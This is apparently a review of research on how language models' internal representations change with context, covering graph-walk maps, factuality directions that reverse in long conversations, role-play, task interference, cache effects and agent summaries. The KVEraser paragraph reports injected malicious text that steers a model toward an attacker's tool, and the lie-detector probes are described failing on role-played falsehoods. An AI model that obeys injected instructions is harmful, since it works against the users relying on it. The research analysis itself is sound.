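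On the 4 × 4 grid, models reached about 40% accuracy on the one-step and two-step rules, which was better than on most other combinations but not far above what simple guessing would achieve. For the one-step rule, picking a random neighbour from the walk would give 33%. That would not help with the two-step rule, but a model could guess by elimination. The six examples use 12 different words and the query is a 13th, so a model that picked at random from the remaining three words would also be right a third of the time.

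Lepori and colleagues checked several other explanations for the poor results:

| Possible problem | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The model cannot infer the rule | Give the coordinates of every word | Much better, and above 75% for some models on the 4 × 4 grid |
| The walk is too short | Use 1,500 tokens | No improvement |
| The model does not connect the examples with the walk | First show three solved tasks with the same words in the same places | Still poor |

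The first check is the most informative because it shows that some models could apply the rules once they had the positions in a usable form. Lepori and colleagues also found that the map was less accurate in the activations of words in the examples than in the activations of the same words in the walk. They take this as evidence that the model does not carry the map over to the new task. Neighbour mixing would produce the same result, since the tokens before the example words are no longer their grid neighbours.

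The map can also disappear during a walk. In OLMo-2-13b, a map of 16 words on a line formed quickly but collapsed later in the prompt, even though the text still followed the same graph.

Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, did better on some tasks. Lepori and colleagues tested four from 2025, two versions each of Gemini 2.5 and GPT-5. Some handled one-step and two-step rules on lines fairly well, but accuracy fell sharply on grids. Both Gemini models were almost perfect when the prompt gave the coordinates, so their difficulty was in recovering the layout from the walk. Because these models can write notes, even a correct answer would not show that they had used a map in their activations.

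### Two graphs in one prompt

Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026), in *Belief or Circuitry?*, argue that Llama-3.1-8B both copies pairs and infers the graph. They built sequences from 100-token segments, each a walk on either a 4 × 4 grid or a ring of 16 words. In one version, the two graphs used the same 16 words in different arrangements. When half of the segments came from each graph, plots showed both maps at once, in orthogonal parts of the activations. They argue that an induction circuit would instead produce a single blend of the two.

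But a blend can contain both maps. Suppose seven words, numbered 0 to 6, form two rings. In the first, each word is next to the words one number away, and in the second, next to those two numbers away, with 6 followed by 0 in the counting. If half of the text comes from each ring, neighbour mixing gives

ẽᵢ = eᵢ + ¼(eᵢ₋₁ + eᵢ₊₁ + eᵢ₋₂ + eᵢ₊₂)

If the seven original vectors are orthogonal and equally long, one can calculate the principal components exactly:

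| Components | Share of the variation | What they draw |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 61% | The first ring |
| 3 and 4 | 31% | The second ring |
| 5 and 6 | 8% | Neither ring |

A single round of averaging therefore puts two complete maps in orthogonal planes without inferring which graph produced which segment. This may not hold for every pair of graphs, but it removes the general argument against mixing. Kowalyshyn and colleagues report no test of neighbour mixing on their own mixed walks, though such a test would need only random vectors and the pairs of words in the prompt.

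Their measurements also fit poorly with the claim that the map develops as the model learns. They report a normalised Dirichlet energy of 0.785 in a short context and 0.828 ± 0.076 at 1,400 tokens, and conclude that the geometry and the behaviour change together. Lower values mean better alignment, so the change is in the wrong direction, though smaller than the reported uncertainty. By their formula, 16 equally distant vectors would score about 1.07 on either graph. Neighbours were therefore somewhat closer than average at both lengths, but there is no evidence in these measurements that the map improved with context.

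Kowalyshyn and colleagues also fitted curves to the model's accuracy and found that it needed more evidence for the grid than for the ring. The grid has more edges and takes 96 bits to describe, compared with 64 for the ring, so they interpret this as a bias toward simpler graphs that copying could not produce. With only two graphs, however, the fitted penalty for complexity is just the difference between their starting values divided by 32 bits. Any other difference between the walks would have the same effect. For instance, a walk on a ring stays in the same area for longer and has only two possible next words at each step, which may make copying easier.

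To test causation, they paired grid prompts with ring prompts that ended in the same word. They copied the residual stream at that word from the grid prompt into the ring prompt and measured how far the model's preference moved from the word's neighbours on the ring towards its neighbours on the grid. The patch closed 60% of the gap at layer 16, 86% at layer 26 and 99% at layer 30. The model has 32 layers, so by layer 30 the activation at the last word probably contains most of the prediction, and replacing it would transfer the grid answer however the model had arrived at it.

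The patch also favoured some grid neighbours that had never appeared next to the final word in the ring prompt. The score for these held-out edges rose from −2.8 at layer 16 to 0.5 at layer 26 and 2.0 at layer 30. The edges were missing only from the prompt that received the patch. The patched activation came from a 1,400-token walk on the grid, which would cross each of the 24 edges about 58 times on average. It could have carried over neighbours that the model had copied from that walk, so the scores don't establish that the model inferred connections it had not seen.

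Steering avoids copying the answer from a single prompt. Kowalyshyn and colleagues averaged the final activations over 1,000 grid prompts and 1,000 ring prompts, then added a multiple of the difference between the averages to new ring prompts. At the highest strength, this closed 45% of the gap, compared with 2% for a random direction. A direction based on shuffled labels had almost no effect. The model therefore has a direction that shifts its predictions from one graph's toward the other's, although the effect was much smaller for held-out edges.

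That direction could still partly reflect word frequency, a simpler property than the layout of a graph. Words at the centre of the grid have twice as many neighbours as words at the corners and occur about twice as often, while all words on a ring are equally common. If each word kept the same place across prompts, the average difference would partly reflect which words are common in grid walks. Shuffling the words' places between prompts would remove this cue. Kowalyshyn and colleagues leave removing individual heads to later work, so they have not measured how much of either effect depends on induction heads.

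### Solved tasks from other graphs

The failures that Lepori and colleagues found may depend on how the prompt presents the task. In *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026) gave models a version of adaptive world modelling with up to 32 complete demonstrations before the final question. Each demonstration had its own random walk, followed by pairs of words two steps apart. The words were fruit names whose places changed between demonstrations, so the model could not copy an answer from an earlier one.

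Demonstrations raised accuracy in nine models from seven families, though the gains shrank as more were added. They helped even when their graphs had a different shape from the one in the question. Lepori and colleagues had found no such benefit from three solved tasks, but their experiment used shorter lists of examples, a single arrangement of the words and different models, so it is unclear which of these differences explains the conflicting results.

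Matsutani and colleagues looked for the map by training a probe that gave each word a few coordinates and predicted that words close together were neighbours. In three Qwen3 models, the probe identified neighbours about equally well with and without demonstrations, and the Dirichlet energy hardly changed. Demonstrations therefore did not improve the answers by improving the map. But they did move the map to different directions in the activations, and a probe trained on prompts with demonstrations could not read it in prompts without them.

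Matsutani and colleagues then deleted the map from the activations for the words in the final walk. They removed the directions that the probe used, trained a new probe on what remained, and repeated this for 20 rounds. This did more damage, relative to deleting random directions, when the prompt contained demonstrations. They conclude that demonstrations make the model rely more on the map, possibly because the demonstrations move it to where later layers can read it.

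This is better evidence that a model uses the map than success at predicting the next word. The correct answer is two steps from the queried word and never directly follows it in the walk, so the model cannot produce it by copying one pair. The argument still has two gaps. First, twenty rounds remove at least 40 directions, which may also contain information that identifies the words, and Matsutani and colleagues note that removing random directions does not control for the loss of other useful information. Second, demonstrations may also teach the model to eliminate unlikely answers, an effect Matsutani and colleagues examine separately.

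### Stored pairs or an inferred graph

Park and colleagues showed that a prompt can leave a map of arbitrary relations in a model's activations. Arditi showed that trained copying heads account for much of the model's performance on the original task, and that averaging over adjacent words could explain the shape of the map. Both results are consistent with the view that a prompt leaves a state that trained circuits use, and neither requires a new circuit. It is less clear whether that state is a record of pairs or a model of the whole graph.

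Researchers could help to decide this by testing next-word predictions on neighbouring pairs that the walk has not yet reached. A 50-token walk on the 4 × 4 grid crosses each edge about twice on average, so it will usually miss some. Suppose "apple" and "bird" are neighbours that have not yet appeared together. After "apple", a model that has inferred the grid from the other edges should give "bird" a higher probability than a distant word that is equally common in the walk, whereas a model that only copies pairs should not. The test requires a short walk, because a 1,400-token walk will almost certainly cross every edge.

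## Long conversations: what counts as factual reverses

Park and colleagues placed words at random on their grid, so the prompt had few facts to contradict. In conversation, people often discuss things the model already has answers to, including what the model itself is. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, studied how Gemma 3 27B represents true and false answers as a conversation goes on. They found that the model can come to represent false answers about the conversation's topic the way it represents true ones, while its representations of unrelated facts stay the same.

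### Fitting a direction for factual answers

They began with yes/no questions about basic science and the model's identity, such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?" The correct answer was "yes" for half of them. They ran each question once with "Yes" as the model's answer and once with "No", and saved the residual stream at the answer token. This shows how the model represents each answer, including the one it would not have given.

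A logistic regression then learned to separate factual from non-factual answers. It gives each activation h a score

φ = w·h + b

where a positive score means "factual" and w is the factuality direction. The regression used 90% of the questions for training and the rest for testing.

The first version, trained on questions with no earlier conversation, failed a simple test. In the test prompt, the user says it is opposite day and asks for the opposite of every real answer, and two questions with false answers follow. False answers to new questions then scored as more factual than true ones. A direction for ethical and unethical answers reversed in the same way. The regression may have found a direction for "the answer to give here", which normally matches the factual answer because developers train chat models to answer truthfully.

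Lampinen and colleagues therefore added opposite-day versions of the questions to the training set, labelled by what is true. Gemma answered 99.0% of general questions correctly without the opposite-day prompt but only 11.8% with it. A direction that tracked only the model's answers would fail on most of the new training data, so the regression had to find one that still worked when the answers flipped.

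### The margin score

The margin score measures how well the direction separates the two answers. If aᵢ⁺ is the factual answer to question qᵢ and aᵢ⁻ the non-factual one, then

margin = Σᵢ [φ(qᵢ, aᵢ⁺) − φ(qᵢ, aᵢ⁻)]

Here is an example with two questions and invented scores:

| Question | Factual answer | Before: factual, non-factual | After: factual, non-factual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are you a god? | No | 2, −1 | −2, 1 |
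| Are you a computer program? | Yes | 1, −1 | 0, −1 |
| Margin | | 3 + 2 = 5 | −3 + 1 = −2 |

The margin becomes negative even though the second question's answers are still in the right order, so a negative margin means that the answers have reversed on balance, but not necessarily for every question. A general drift towards "non-factual" cannot produce a reversal by itself, because adding the same amount to both scores would leave the margin unchanged.

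### Which answers change sides

The main experiments used two conversations. One was a published discussion with another model about whether it was conscious. In the other, the model describes the spiritual power of chakras (energy centres in the body, according to some Indian traditions) and ends up calling itself a god. The experimenters inserted these conversations into Gemma's context as if Gemma had written them, then asked their questions.

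The margin for general facts stayed roughly the same throughout both conversations, while the margin for questions about the topic became negative. Gemma's own answers changed as follows:

| Questions | Correct with no conversation | Correct after consciousness conversation | Correct after chakra conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| Model's identity | 90.0% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
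| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | Not reported |
| Chakras | 77.8% | Not reported | 0% |

The fall to 0% is hard to dismiss, but the consciousness result is less clear. Its percentages are consistent with a set of only 22 questions, 8 of them answered correctly at the end, and random guessing would score that low or lower about one time in seven. The answer key is also debatable, because it counts a denial of subjective experience as the factual answer. Lampinen and colleagues included the chakra conversation partly because its answers should be less ambiguous.

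The stability of general facts may be partly due to how the researchers chose the layer to analyze. They considered how well it classified general questions after the same conversations. But the pattern was similar in most later layers, starting at around layer 24 to 26, where factuality could first be read reliably.

Gemma also showed the reversal in a conversation about consciousness in which it wrote its own replies. The 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 showed a somewhat weaker effect, and the 4-billion version changed little, perhaps because it is worse at using long contexts. In Qwen3 14B, the opposite-day prompt also reversed the simpler directions. The consciousness test was not possible with Qwen because it got only 52.2% of those questions right even without a conversation.

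### Playing a role or changing a belief

Lampinen and colleagues think Gemma is more likely to represent false claims as true because they fit the role it is playing than because the conversation has changed something like its beliefs. Their best evidence comes from a conversation in which two copies of a model argue about whether they are conscious. The margin for questions about consciousness moved back and forth as the context alternated between the two sides, whereas a lasting change of belief should not reverse with every change of speaker.

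A correction had a similar effect. The researchers ended the chakra conversation with one more exchange, in which the user asks for a review and the model criticises its earlier replies. The margin for chakra questions moved much of the way back but did not become positive. Unexpectedly, the margin for general facts also shrank, although Gemma still answered 94.8% of those questions correctly.

Stories had much less effect than conversations. The representations hardly changed after a story, supposedly written by the model, about a civilisation inside the sun. They changed somewhat more after a story about a conscious language model named Gemma. This fits the role-play explanation, because telling a story doesn't involve claiming that it is true. But the stories also differed from the conversations in content, so a better comparison would present the chakra conversation itself as fiction.

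*Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses "belief" to mean what a model says and does. After ten rounds of debate with another model, GPT-5 changed its stated position on 54.7% of moral and safety questions. The safety questions were ones that models had disagreed on, so positions on them may have been unusually easy to shift. Grok 4 changed its position on 27.2% of political questions after reading long political texts.

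These changes do not seem to depend on particular facts in the texts. In a smaller test with conservative texts, Grok 4 changed 90% of its answers, and it still did so when Geng and colleagues blanked out the 200 sentences most relevant to each question. A text's general outlook may therefore matter more than its specific arguments. That outlook could affect answers by changing the model's beliefs or by suggesting a role, and the study did not examine activations to find out which.

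Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, give "belief" a mathematical meaning. They gave Llama-3.1-8B up to 128 question-and-answer pairs in the voice of, say, a narcissist, then measured the probability p that its next answer would fit that persona. Their formula is

log(p/(1 − p)) = b + γN^(1−α) + am

Here b is the model's initial leaning, N is the number of examples, and γ and α determine how much the examples count. The last term is the effect of steering the model with m times a fixed vector, and a sets its strength.

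Suppose b = −4, γ = 1 and α = 0.5, with no steering. Then p is 12% after four examples, 50% after 16 and 88% after 36, so it rises slowly, then quickly, then slowly again. If steering adds 2 to b, the model reaches 50% after four examples instead of 16. Across five personas, the formula's predictions for steering strengths left out of the fit had an average correlation of 0.98 with the model's behaviour.

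In this formula, belief concerns which persona the prompt calls for. Bigelow and colleagues assume that this belief equals the probability of an answer in that persona, so a good fit does not show that the model accepts what the persona says. A model could become almost certain that it should speak as a god without representing "I am a god" as true. The two explanations are compatible in this sense of belief.

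However, the formula alone does not explain the rapid reversals in the argument. In the case above, the 37th example adds only 0.08 to the log-odds, so one contrary example should not undo the previous 36. To cause these reversals, a change of speaker would have to be much stronger evidence than an ordinary example. Bigelow and colleagues did not test this, because all their examples pointed the same way.

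Role-play does not always reverse a measure of truth, either. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had models play historical figures such as Darwin. They tested claims that the figure would have accepted but that are now known to be false, such as the claim that a "luminiferous aether" carries light. A persona prompt, or a list of biographical facts in the context, changed what Llama 3.3 70B said, but a truth probe still classified these claims as false. Their probe scores moved slightly towards true, relative to those of false claims the figure would have rejected.

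A model that had accepted the claims should also defend them when someone objects. Llama defended them only 14.2% of the time, even after fine-tuning on the characters' answers. This supports the idea that a model can play a role without adopting its beliefs. Role-play is also an incomplete explanation for what happened in Gemma, since it left the probe's classifications mostly unchanged in Llama. The models, probes and contexts all differed, so it is unclear which difference matters.

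### Why the probe cannot decide

A fixed probe returns only the number w·h + b, which can change sign for several reasons. The representation of the answer may have moved from "false" to "true" along a direction that still means the same thing. The direction may mean something different in the new context. Or it may never have represented truth, only something that happened to match it throughout the probe's training set.

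The opposite-day examples exclude one such mistake but leave room for another. Take a question whose true answer is "no", and compare three things that the direction might track:

| Context | True answer | Answer the context calls for | Answer the current character would think true |
|---|---|---|---|
| No conversation | No | No | No |
| Opposite day | No | Yes | No |
| Chakra conversation | No | Yes | Yes |

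The first two contexts match the training set. They separate the truth from the answer the model is supposed to give, but not from what the character believes, because someone playing the opposite-day game still knows the real answers. A direction that represents what the character believes would therefore pass every test in training and reverse in the chakra conversation. The model could still represent the real answer elsewhere.

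After the conversation, the same direction still separates true from false answers to general science questions, so its meaning cannot have reversed for everything. But a character who claims to be a god may still hold ordinary views about sound and space, so the direction could represent either truth or the character's view.

*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) supports the possibility that factual information survives elsewhere. The researchers tested lie-detection probes on models playing characters such as flat-earthers. They placed true and false answers after the same persona prompt and calculated how often each probe scored a true answer above a false one. In Llama 3.3 70B, one earlier probe did so only 33% of the time, worse than guessing. Several probes appeared to track whether an answer followed instructions or was likely in its context.

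Von Klinski and colleagues' own probe was right 98% of the time. They trained it on plain statements, negated statements, and questions for which the system prompt demanded the wrong answer, much like opposite day. It scored at least 90% in all three models tested, including Gemma 3 27B. Gemma can therefore represent true and false answers differently while playing a character, at least in a single exchange. They did not test long conversations. If their probe still worked after the chakra conversation, Gemma must have kept the factual information, and the reversed direction would probably represent something else. If the probe reversed too, it would remain unclear whether Gemma had kept that information.

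### The same push with the opposite effect

For their steering tests, Lampinen and colleagues fitted a new direction at the token just before the answer, where activations can still influence the output. The direction separated questions whose true answer is "yes" from those whose true answer is "no", again with and without the opposite-day prompt. Adding it to the activations made Gemma more likely to answer "yes" when there was no earlier conversation. After the chakra conversation, adding it made Gemma more likely to answer "no" to the chakra questions. In the consciousness conversation, adding it still made "yes" more likely.

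The reversal shows that later layers respond to the direction differently depending on the context, which the probe could not show. If they calculated the advantage of "yes" over "no" as u·h + c, with a fixed vector u, then adding m times the direction d would change the advantage by m(u·d) in every conversation, and the effect could not reverse.

The result conflicts with the formula of Bigelow and colleagues, in which steering adds the same amount, am, in every context. They found that the formula was a good approximation for their personas, but only within a limited range of steering strengths. Very strong steering pushes activations outside their normal range, which might also contribute to the reversal in Gemma.

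The steering tests do not settle what the original factuality direction means, because they used a different direction at a different token. Lampinen and colleagues acknowledge that they have neither shown that the original direction influences the answers nor found the mechanism that changes the representations. The experiments support the view that a conversation leaves a state in the activations that affects later processing. They provide little evidence about whether different heads become active, since the researchers did not remove or patch any.

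### Tools that assume fixed meanings

The same difficulty affects sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for finding concepts in activations. A sparse autoencoder approximates each activation as a sum of a few vectors from a large learned dictionary. Researchers usually give each vector one label, such as "deception", and apply it wherever the vector appears. Lampinen and colleagues warn that such a label may be correct at the start of a conversation and wrong later.

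*Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager and colleagues, 2025) describes a related problem in how these tools learn. The training objective penalises each token's code separately, which implicitly assumes that concepts at different tokens are independent and that every token needs about the same number of concepts. Real activations fit neither assumption. Up to 80% of the variance in an activation could be expressed using the activations of the previous 500 tokens, and activations varied in more dimensions later in a text.

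Their alternative, Temporal Feature Analysis, splits each activation into a part predictable from the context and a new part, and treats only the new part as independent across tokens. This could help separate a slowly changing role from the content of the latest message. Determining whether a direction represents truth or a character's view would still require contexts where the two differ.

### Different contexts, different geometry

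A conversation's effect on one direction says little about the overall shape of the activations. Hosseini, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models*, measured that shape in Gemma 2 27B. They treated the activations at successive tokens as points on a path. If vₖ is the step from token k to the next, the bend between two steps is the angle

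cₖ = arccos(vₖ·vₖ₊₁ / (‖vₖ‖‖vₖ₊₁‖))

Two steps in the same direction give an angle of 0°, and a right-angled turn gives 90°. A straighter path might make the next token easier to predict, because the model could continue in the same direction.

The path became straighter in the middle layers for ordinary text, but much less when the words were in random order. In random walks on a 6 × 6 grid of words, the path became straighter as the context grew and the model's predictions improved. It did not consistently do so in few-shot prompts. In the country-to-capital task, the path through the repeated formatting became straighter with more examples, but the path through the answers did not. On riddles, the answer path was less straight after eight examples than after one.

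Hosseini and colleagues also tested whether the model could predict word pairs it had not seen in the walk. They assigned four related words, such as animals, to each place on a hidden grid and showed the model one of the four at random on each visit. Some pairs of words from neighbouring places never appeared together in the context, yet the model still favoured them over words from places that were not neighbours. This requires more than copying exact pairs, but it may not require a map of the grid. If "bread" has followed "cow", an attention head that matches words by category could also predict "bread" after "horse".

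They compare the model to a Swiss Army knife, with different strategies for different kinds of context. The contrast between random walks and few-shot answers fits this idea, but they made no interventions, and the shape of a path does not show which components produced it. The same heads could produce a straight path for one prompt and a bent one for another only because the prompts contain different information for them to move.

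## What remains after the task changes or the prompt ends

In the argument about consciousness, Gemma's representations switched to match whichever side was speaking. Other models adapt less completely when the context changes. In *When Context Sticks*, Rød, Streit and colleagues (2026) gave small transformers examples of one task followed by examples of another, and found that the first task still distorted the answers.

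### From a linear task to a quadratic one

They trained 12-layer transformers in the style of GPT-2 on inputs with two coordinates. Every prompt used new random coefficients, and its task was one of these:

y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

y = (w₁x₁² + w₂x₂²)/√3

No training prompt mixed linear and quadratic examples. In the test, Rød and colleagues gave the model 0 to 20 linear examples, then 0 to 20 quadratic ones, and then a quadratic query. They ran 1,000 trials for each combination and repeated the test with the order reversed.

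The outputs contain no noise, so two quadratic examples are enough to determine the two coefficients. Without any linear examples, the error was almost always zero once the model had seen more than two quadratic ones. The more linear examples the model saw first, the higher the error. Additional quadratic examples lowered it again, but with diminishing returns. For comparison, a model that always answered zero would have a mean squared error of 2, and one that kept applying the old linear function would have 4.

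Simple averaging would produce much the same pattern, so the interference doesn't require a special task state that resists change. If the model gave every example equal weight when working out the task, 20 linear examples would still have 91% of the weight after two quadratic examples, 67% after ten and 50% after 20. Averaging would also explain why the first few linear examples interfered most when few quadratic ones followed. With two quadratic examples, the first four linear ones would have 67% of the weight, and the next 16 would add only 24 percentage points.

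Recovery also depended on the order of training:

| Curriculum | First half of training | Second half | Recovery after a switch to quadratic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential | Linear | Quadratic | Fastest |
| Mixed | Linear | Both | Slower |
| Random | Both | Both | Slowest and least complete |

The sequential model's result overstates its ability to switch, because the same model did much worse when the prompt went from quadratic to linear functions. It had stopped training on linear functions halfway through. A model that treats almost every prompt as quadratic barely needs to change when the quadratic examples arrive. The mixed and random models performed similarly in both directions, so they are a fairer test of switching.

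None of these models was trained to ignore early examples, since each training prompt used a single function. Rød and colleagues left out prompts in which the function changed, to see how the learned procedure would generalise. Training on such prompts might remove much of the interference.

Some evidence of interference also comes from a language model. Rød and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Coleman and colleagues with the chat model Vicuna-13B. The model answered every question about a set of short stories correctly when each story had its own prompt, but only about 75% when one prompt contained eight stories. Summarising the earlier stories did not prevent the decline, but removing the oldest ones could stop it.

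### Agents that carry on with the old task

An old task can also keep influencing a model through the record of its earlier actions. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents*, studied models that choose actions step by step in a simulated household (ALFWorld), science laboratory (ScienceWorld) and online shop (WebShop). In prompts taken from partway through a task, they replaced the task description but kept the record of earlier actions and observations. On a product page, for instance, the customer might now want red instead of blue. The researchers counted how often the model still chose the old task's next action, which was wrong for the new task.

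They tested seven models on 458 such prompts, before and during fine-tuning on recorded tasks. Some of the results were:

| Model and environment | Before fine-tuning | After 20 steps | After 800 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-8B, ALFWorld | 6.0% | 14.0% | 55.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ALFWorld | 2.6% | 11.1% | 42.9% |
| Qwen3-8B, ALFWorld | 0.6% | 3.5% | 14.3% |
| Qwen3-8B, WebShop | 7.4% | 5.5% | 12.0% |
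| Qwen3-4B, WebShop | 10.0% | 10.3% | 8.6% |

Persistence rose in 20 of the 21 combinations of model and environment. Part of the increase may come from formatting, because a response without a readable action counted as not repeating the old action, and models may give more such responses before fine-tuning. But persistence kept rising long after step 20, by which time the models had probably learned the format.

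Liu and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning teaches models to predict the next action from the situation, since that is often enough to match the recorded action. In one case, a Qwen3-8B model that had been trained to restate its task wrote, correctly, that it had to put two cellphones in the safe. Although the new task was clearly available to it, the model then put the phone it was holding in a drawer, as the old task required.

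Larger models can also keep acting without a usable task. When Liu and colleagues replaced the task description with "xxxx" and allowed clarifying questions, GPT-5.6-Sol, an OpenAI model from 2026, still acted in 81.3% of its ALFWorld responses. It acted 99.7% of the time when the history suggested an obvious next step and 28.9% of the time when an important choice was still open.

In the replacement test, the model read the altered prompt from the beginning, so the old task could have persisted only through the text of the history, not through leftover activations. An agent that receives a new task during a live session has both that text and everything it computed under the old task.

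### Old tokens or newer ones

When a prompt contains both tasks, the old one can affect the answer in two ways. The keys and values for its tokens are still in the cache, so the query can attend to them directly. The representations of newer tokens may also carry information about the old task, because the model computed them with that task in context.

An experiment could separate these causes with a prompt that lists ten capitals and then ten currencies:

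| | Currency examples computed with the capitals visible | Currency examples computed with the capitals hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Query can read the capitals | Both routes open | Direct reading only |
| Query cannot read the capitals | Newer tokens only | Neither route |

Every token would keep its original position, so changes in position could not affect the result. The experimenter would also have to hide the capitals from every query token. *Ask Twice, Look Twice* (2026), which studies models that process images and text, points out that blocking only the final token still lets the tokens just before it pass the information on.

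Rød and colleagues did not run this test, but others have run similar experiments with changed facts. *Models Take Notes at Prefill* (Li, 2026) used prompts with a rule, such as "cancel an order only if its status is pending", and then changed the status to "shipped". Replacing only the cached keys and values of the status recovered about −3% of the correct change in Llama-3.1-8B's decision, effectively none of it. Recomputing everything after the status recovered all of it. The model had already computed the decision while processing the prompt and stored it at later tokens, often punctuation and line breaks.

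In three models, replacing the eight most important later tokens recovered 74–79% of the change, compared with at most 3.5% for eight random ones. The contrast was weaker in two other model families (95% versus 48%), so the conclusion may not always be concentrated in so few tokens. When Qwen3-8B wrote out its reasoning before deciding, however, replacing the status alone was enough, presumably because the model read the status again.

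Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Positions Are Not Facts*, kept the two routes apart in a task with several linked facts. One prompt says that Mike Mignola, who works for Dark Horse Comics, created the character Abe Sapien, and later changes the creator to Andrew Stanton, who works for Pixar. A question about the current creator's employer requires "Pixar", while a question about the earlier records requires "Dark Horse Comics". The researchers hid the old record from the question, and then also recomputed the later tokens without it:

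| Model | Question | Old record hidden | Old record hidden, later tokens recomputed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Earlier records | 74.0% | 32.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | Current | 86.3% | 93.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Earlier records | 80.2% | 60.3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Current | 66.3% | 69.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | Earlier records | 82.3% | 44.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | Current | 84.2% | 95.7% |

When the models could read the old record, they answered 86–97% of the questions about earlier records correctly. They kept most of that ability when they could no longer read it, so the later tokens must have carried much of the information they needed. That information also interfered with answering current questions, at least in the two Qwen models (Llama's small gain could be chance). Shifting the later tokens to new positions without recomputing them made almost no difference.

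Instructions can also keep affecting a model's output after their own keys and values are deleted from the cache. In *KVEraser*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) inserted malicious text telling Qwen3-8B to choose the wrong tool, then deleted that text's keys and values. The model still chose the attacker's tool in about 53 of 100 cases.

Not every failure after a deletion is a sign that the old content remains, though. In another of their tests, the prompt gave two numbers for the same key and the researchers deleted the first. The model often gave the remaining number along with others that matched neither of the original two, which looks more like damage from an inconsistent cache. Hiding old text can also remove something the new task needs. When a record of "12 hours" changed to "18" in the same unit, six of Zhou and colleagues' eight models gave fewer complete answers if the whole first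 record was hidden, but none did if only the number was hidden.

Both routes therefore exist, and the newer tokens can matter more than the old ones. But these experiments changed facts and instructions, and a model may be less likely to store anything about capitals when it processes a list of currencies. Explaining the interference in few-shot prompts would still require the four-way test.

### After the cache is gone

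An ordinary transformer keeps nothing from a conversation once it ends and its cache is discarded, because the model's weights have not changed. A user who taught it that "bar" means a complaint would have to teach it again in a new conversation.

Companies keep caches between requests to save computing time. But a token's keys and values depend on everything before it, so exact reuse requires a new prompt that starts with the same text (*Memory as a cache*, 2026). The model would have computed the same numbers anyway, so the cache makes it faster but adds no information. Anything else persists only if the software saves it and supplies it again, or if training changes the weights.

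### Saving activations

A complete saved cache preserves the most. Loading it lets the same model continue exactly where it stopped, with both the original details and the conclusions it had already stored. A saved cache can also be placed in a new conversation after its keys are rotated to match their new positions. Li tested this on 1,540 questions about long conversations, typically of about 20,000 tokens. Compared with processing the text again, accuracy was within 1.5 percentage points in three Qwen3 models and 2.7 points lower in Llama-3.1-8B.

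A separately computed cache cannot contain conclusions that depend on text the model had not processed. In another of Li's tests, a decision depended on two linked facts. The model's decisions agreed with a full recomputation 76% of the time when both facts were in the same saved block, but only 46% of the time when each fact had its own block.

A task vector preserves much less than the cache. In Llama-3.1-8B, the vector has 4,096 numbers, whereas the cache stores 65,536 for every token (a key and a value of 1,024 numbers each in each of 32 layers). The vector may carry the task into a new conversation, but not the list of examples.

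A small change to the activations can be very effective when the task is only to select something. In *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models* (2026), an edit to early activations made Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-14B use the second of two facts despite an instruction to read the first. Across edits in both directions, the models switched answers on all 512 prompts where the facts gave opposite answers, while random edits changed none. Components that had responded to the first fact now responded mainly to the second, so the same parts of the model were carrying different information. But both facts were still in the prompt, and such an edit could not restore them in a conversation that lacked them.

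### Saving a summary

Long-running agents often replace their history with a summary. This discards all the activations, and the model has to rebuild its state by reading the new text. *CompAct-Bench* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested how much of an agent's progress survives this. It used 200 tasks in web search, programming and office work that an agent had solved in all three attempts. Partway through each task, one of twelve recent models condensed the history to about 10% of its length, and the original agent continued from the summary.

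On average, the agent then completed 56.7% of the tasks, and 68.5% with summaries from the best model, Claude Opus 5. Some of this loss may come from the test's step limit. The agent could take only as many further steps as one successful run had needed, so it might sometimes have failed even with its full history.

The results also depended on where the agent's progress was stored:

| Point at which the summary replaced the history | Web search | Programming |
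|---|---|---|
| 25% of the way through | 52.9% | 64.0% |
| 50% | 42.6% | 72.7% |
| 75% | 34.6% | 86.1% |

A search agent's findings exist mainly in its context, so summarizing that context late in a task can lose more of them. A programming agent has also saved work in the files it changed. At the 75% point, with those files but no history, it completed 71.9% of the tasks, compared with 15.6% when it had to start again from the original files. Part of what seems to be an agent's memory can therefore be stored outside the model.

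Summaries can also introduce errors. Chen and colleagues found that some summaries presented tentative evidence as settled, which led the agent to stop too early. Others left out completed work, and the agent used up its remaining steps repeating it.

### Training the prompt into the weights

Context distillation trains a model to behave without a prompt as it did with the prompt. One copy of the model, the teacher, answers queries x with the prompt c in its context. A second copy, the student, sees only the queries, and training adjusts its weights from θ to θ′ to reduce the average of

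KL(p_θ(· | c, x) ‖ p_θ′(· | x))

This quantity is zero when the student gives every possible answer the same probability as the teacher. In the regression example, the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4) led the model to answer 6.0 for the query 3. A student of the form ŷ = wx can match this without the pairs by learning w = 2.0. The prompt's temporary weight change is then an actual change to the student's weight. The student keeps the prompted behaviour on queries similar to those in the training set, but not necessarily the prompt's wording or the ability to quote it.

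The new weights also affect inputs that the prompt would not have affected. Li measured this with LoRA, a method that trains a small addition to a model's weights. After training on one order's change from "pending" to "shipped", Llama-3.1-8B made the right decision about that order. But it made the wrong decision about every other order that was still pending, and changed half of a set of unrelated decisions. Adding a correction to the context fixed the original decision without either side effect.

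Li trained the model on one changed fact rather than distilling a whole prompt, so the damage may differ in size. But the basic problem is the same, because all conversations use one set of weights. A company could avoid some of this problem by storing a separate addition to the weights for each user and loading it only when needed.

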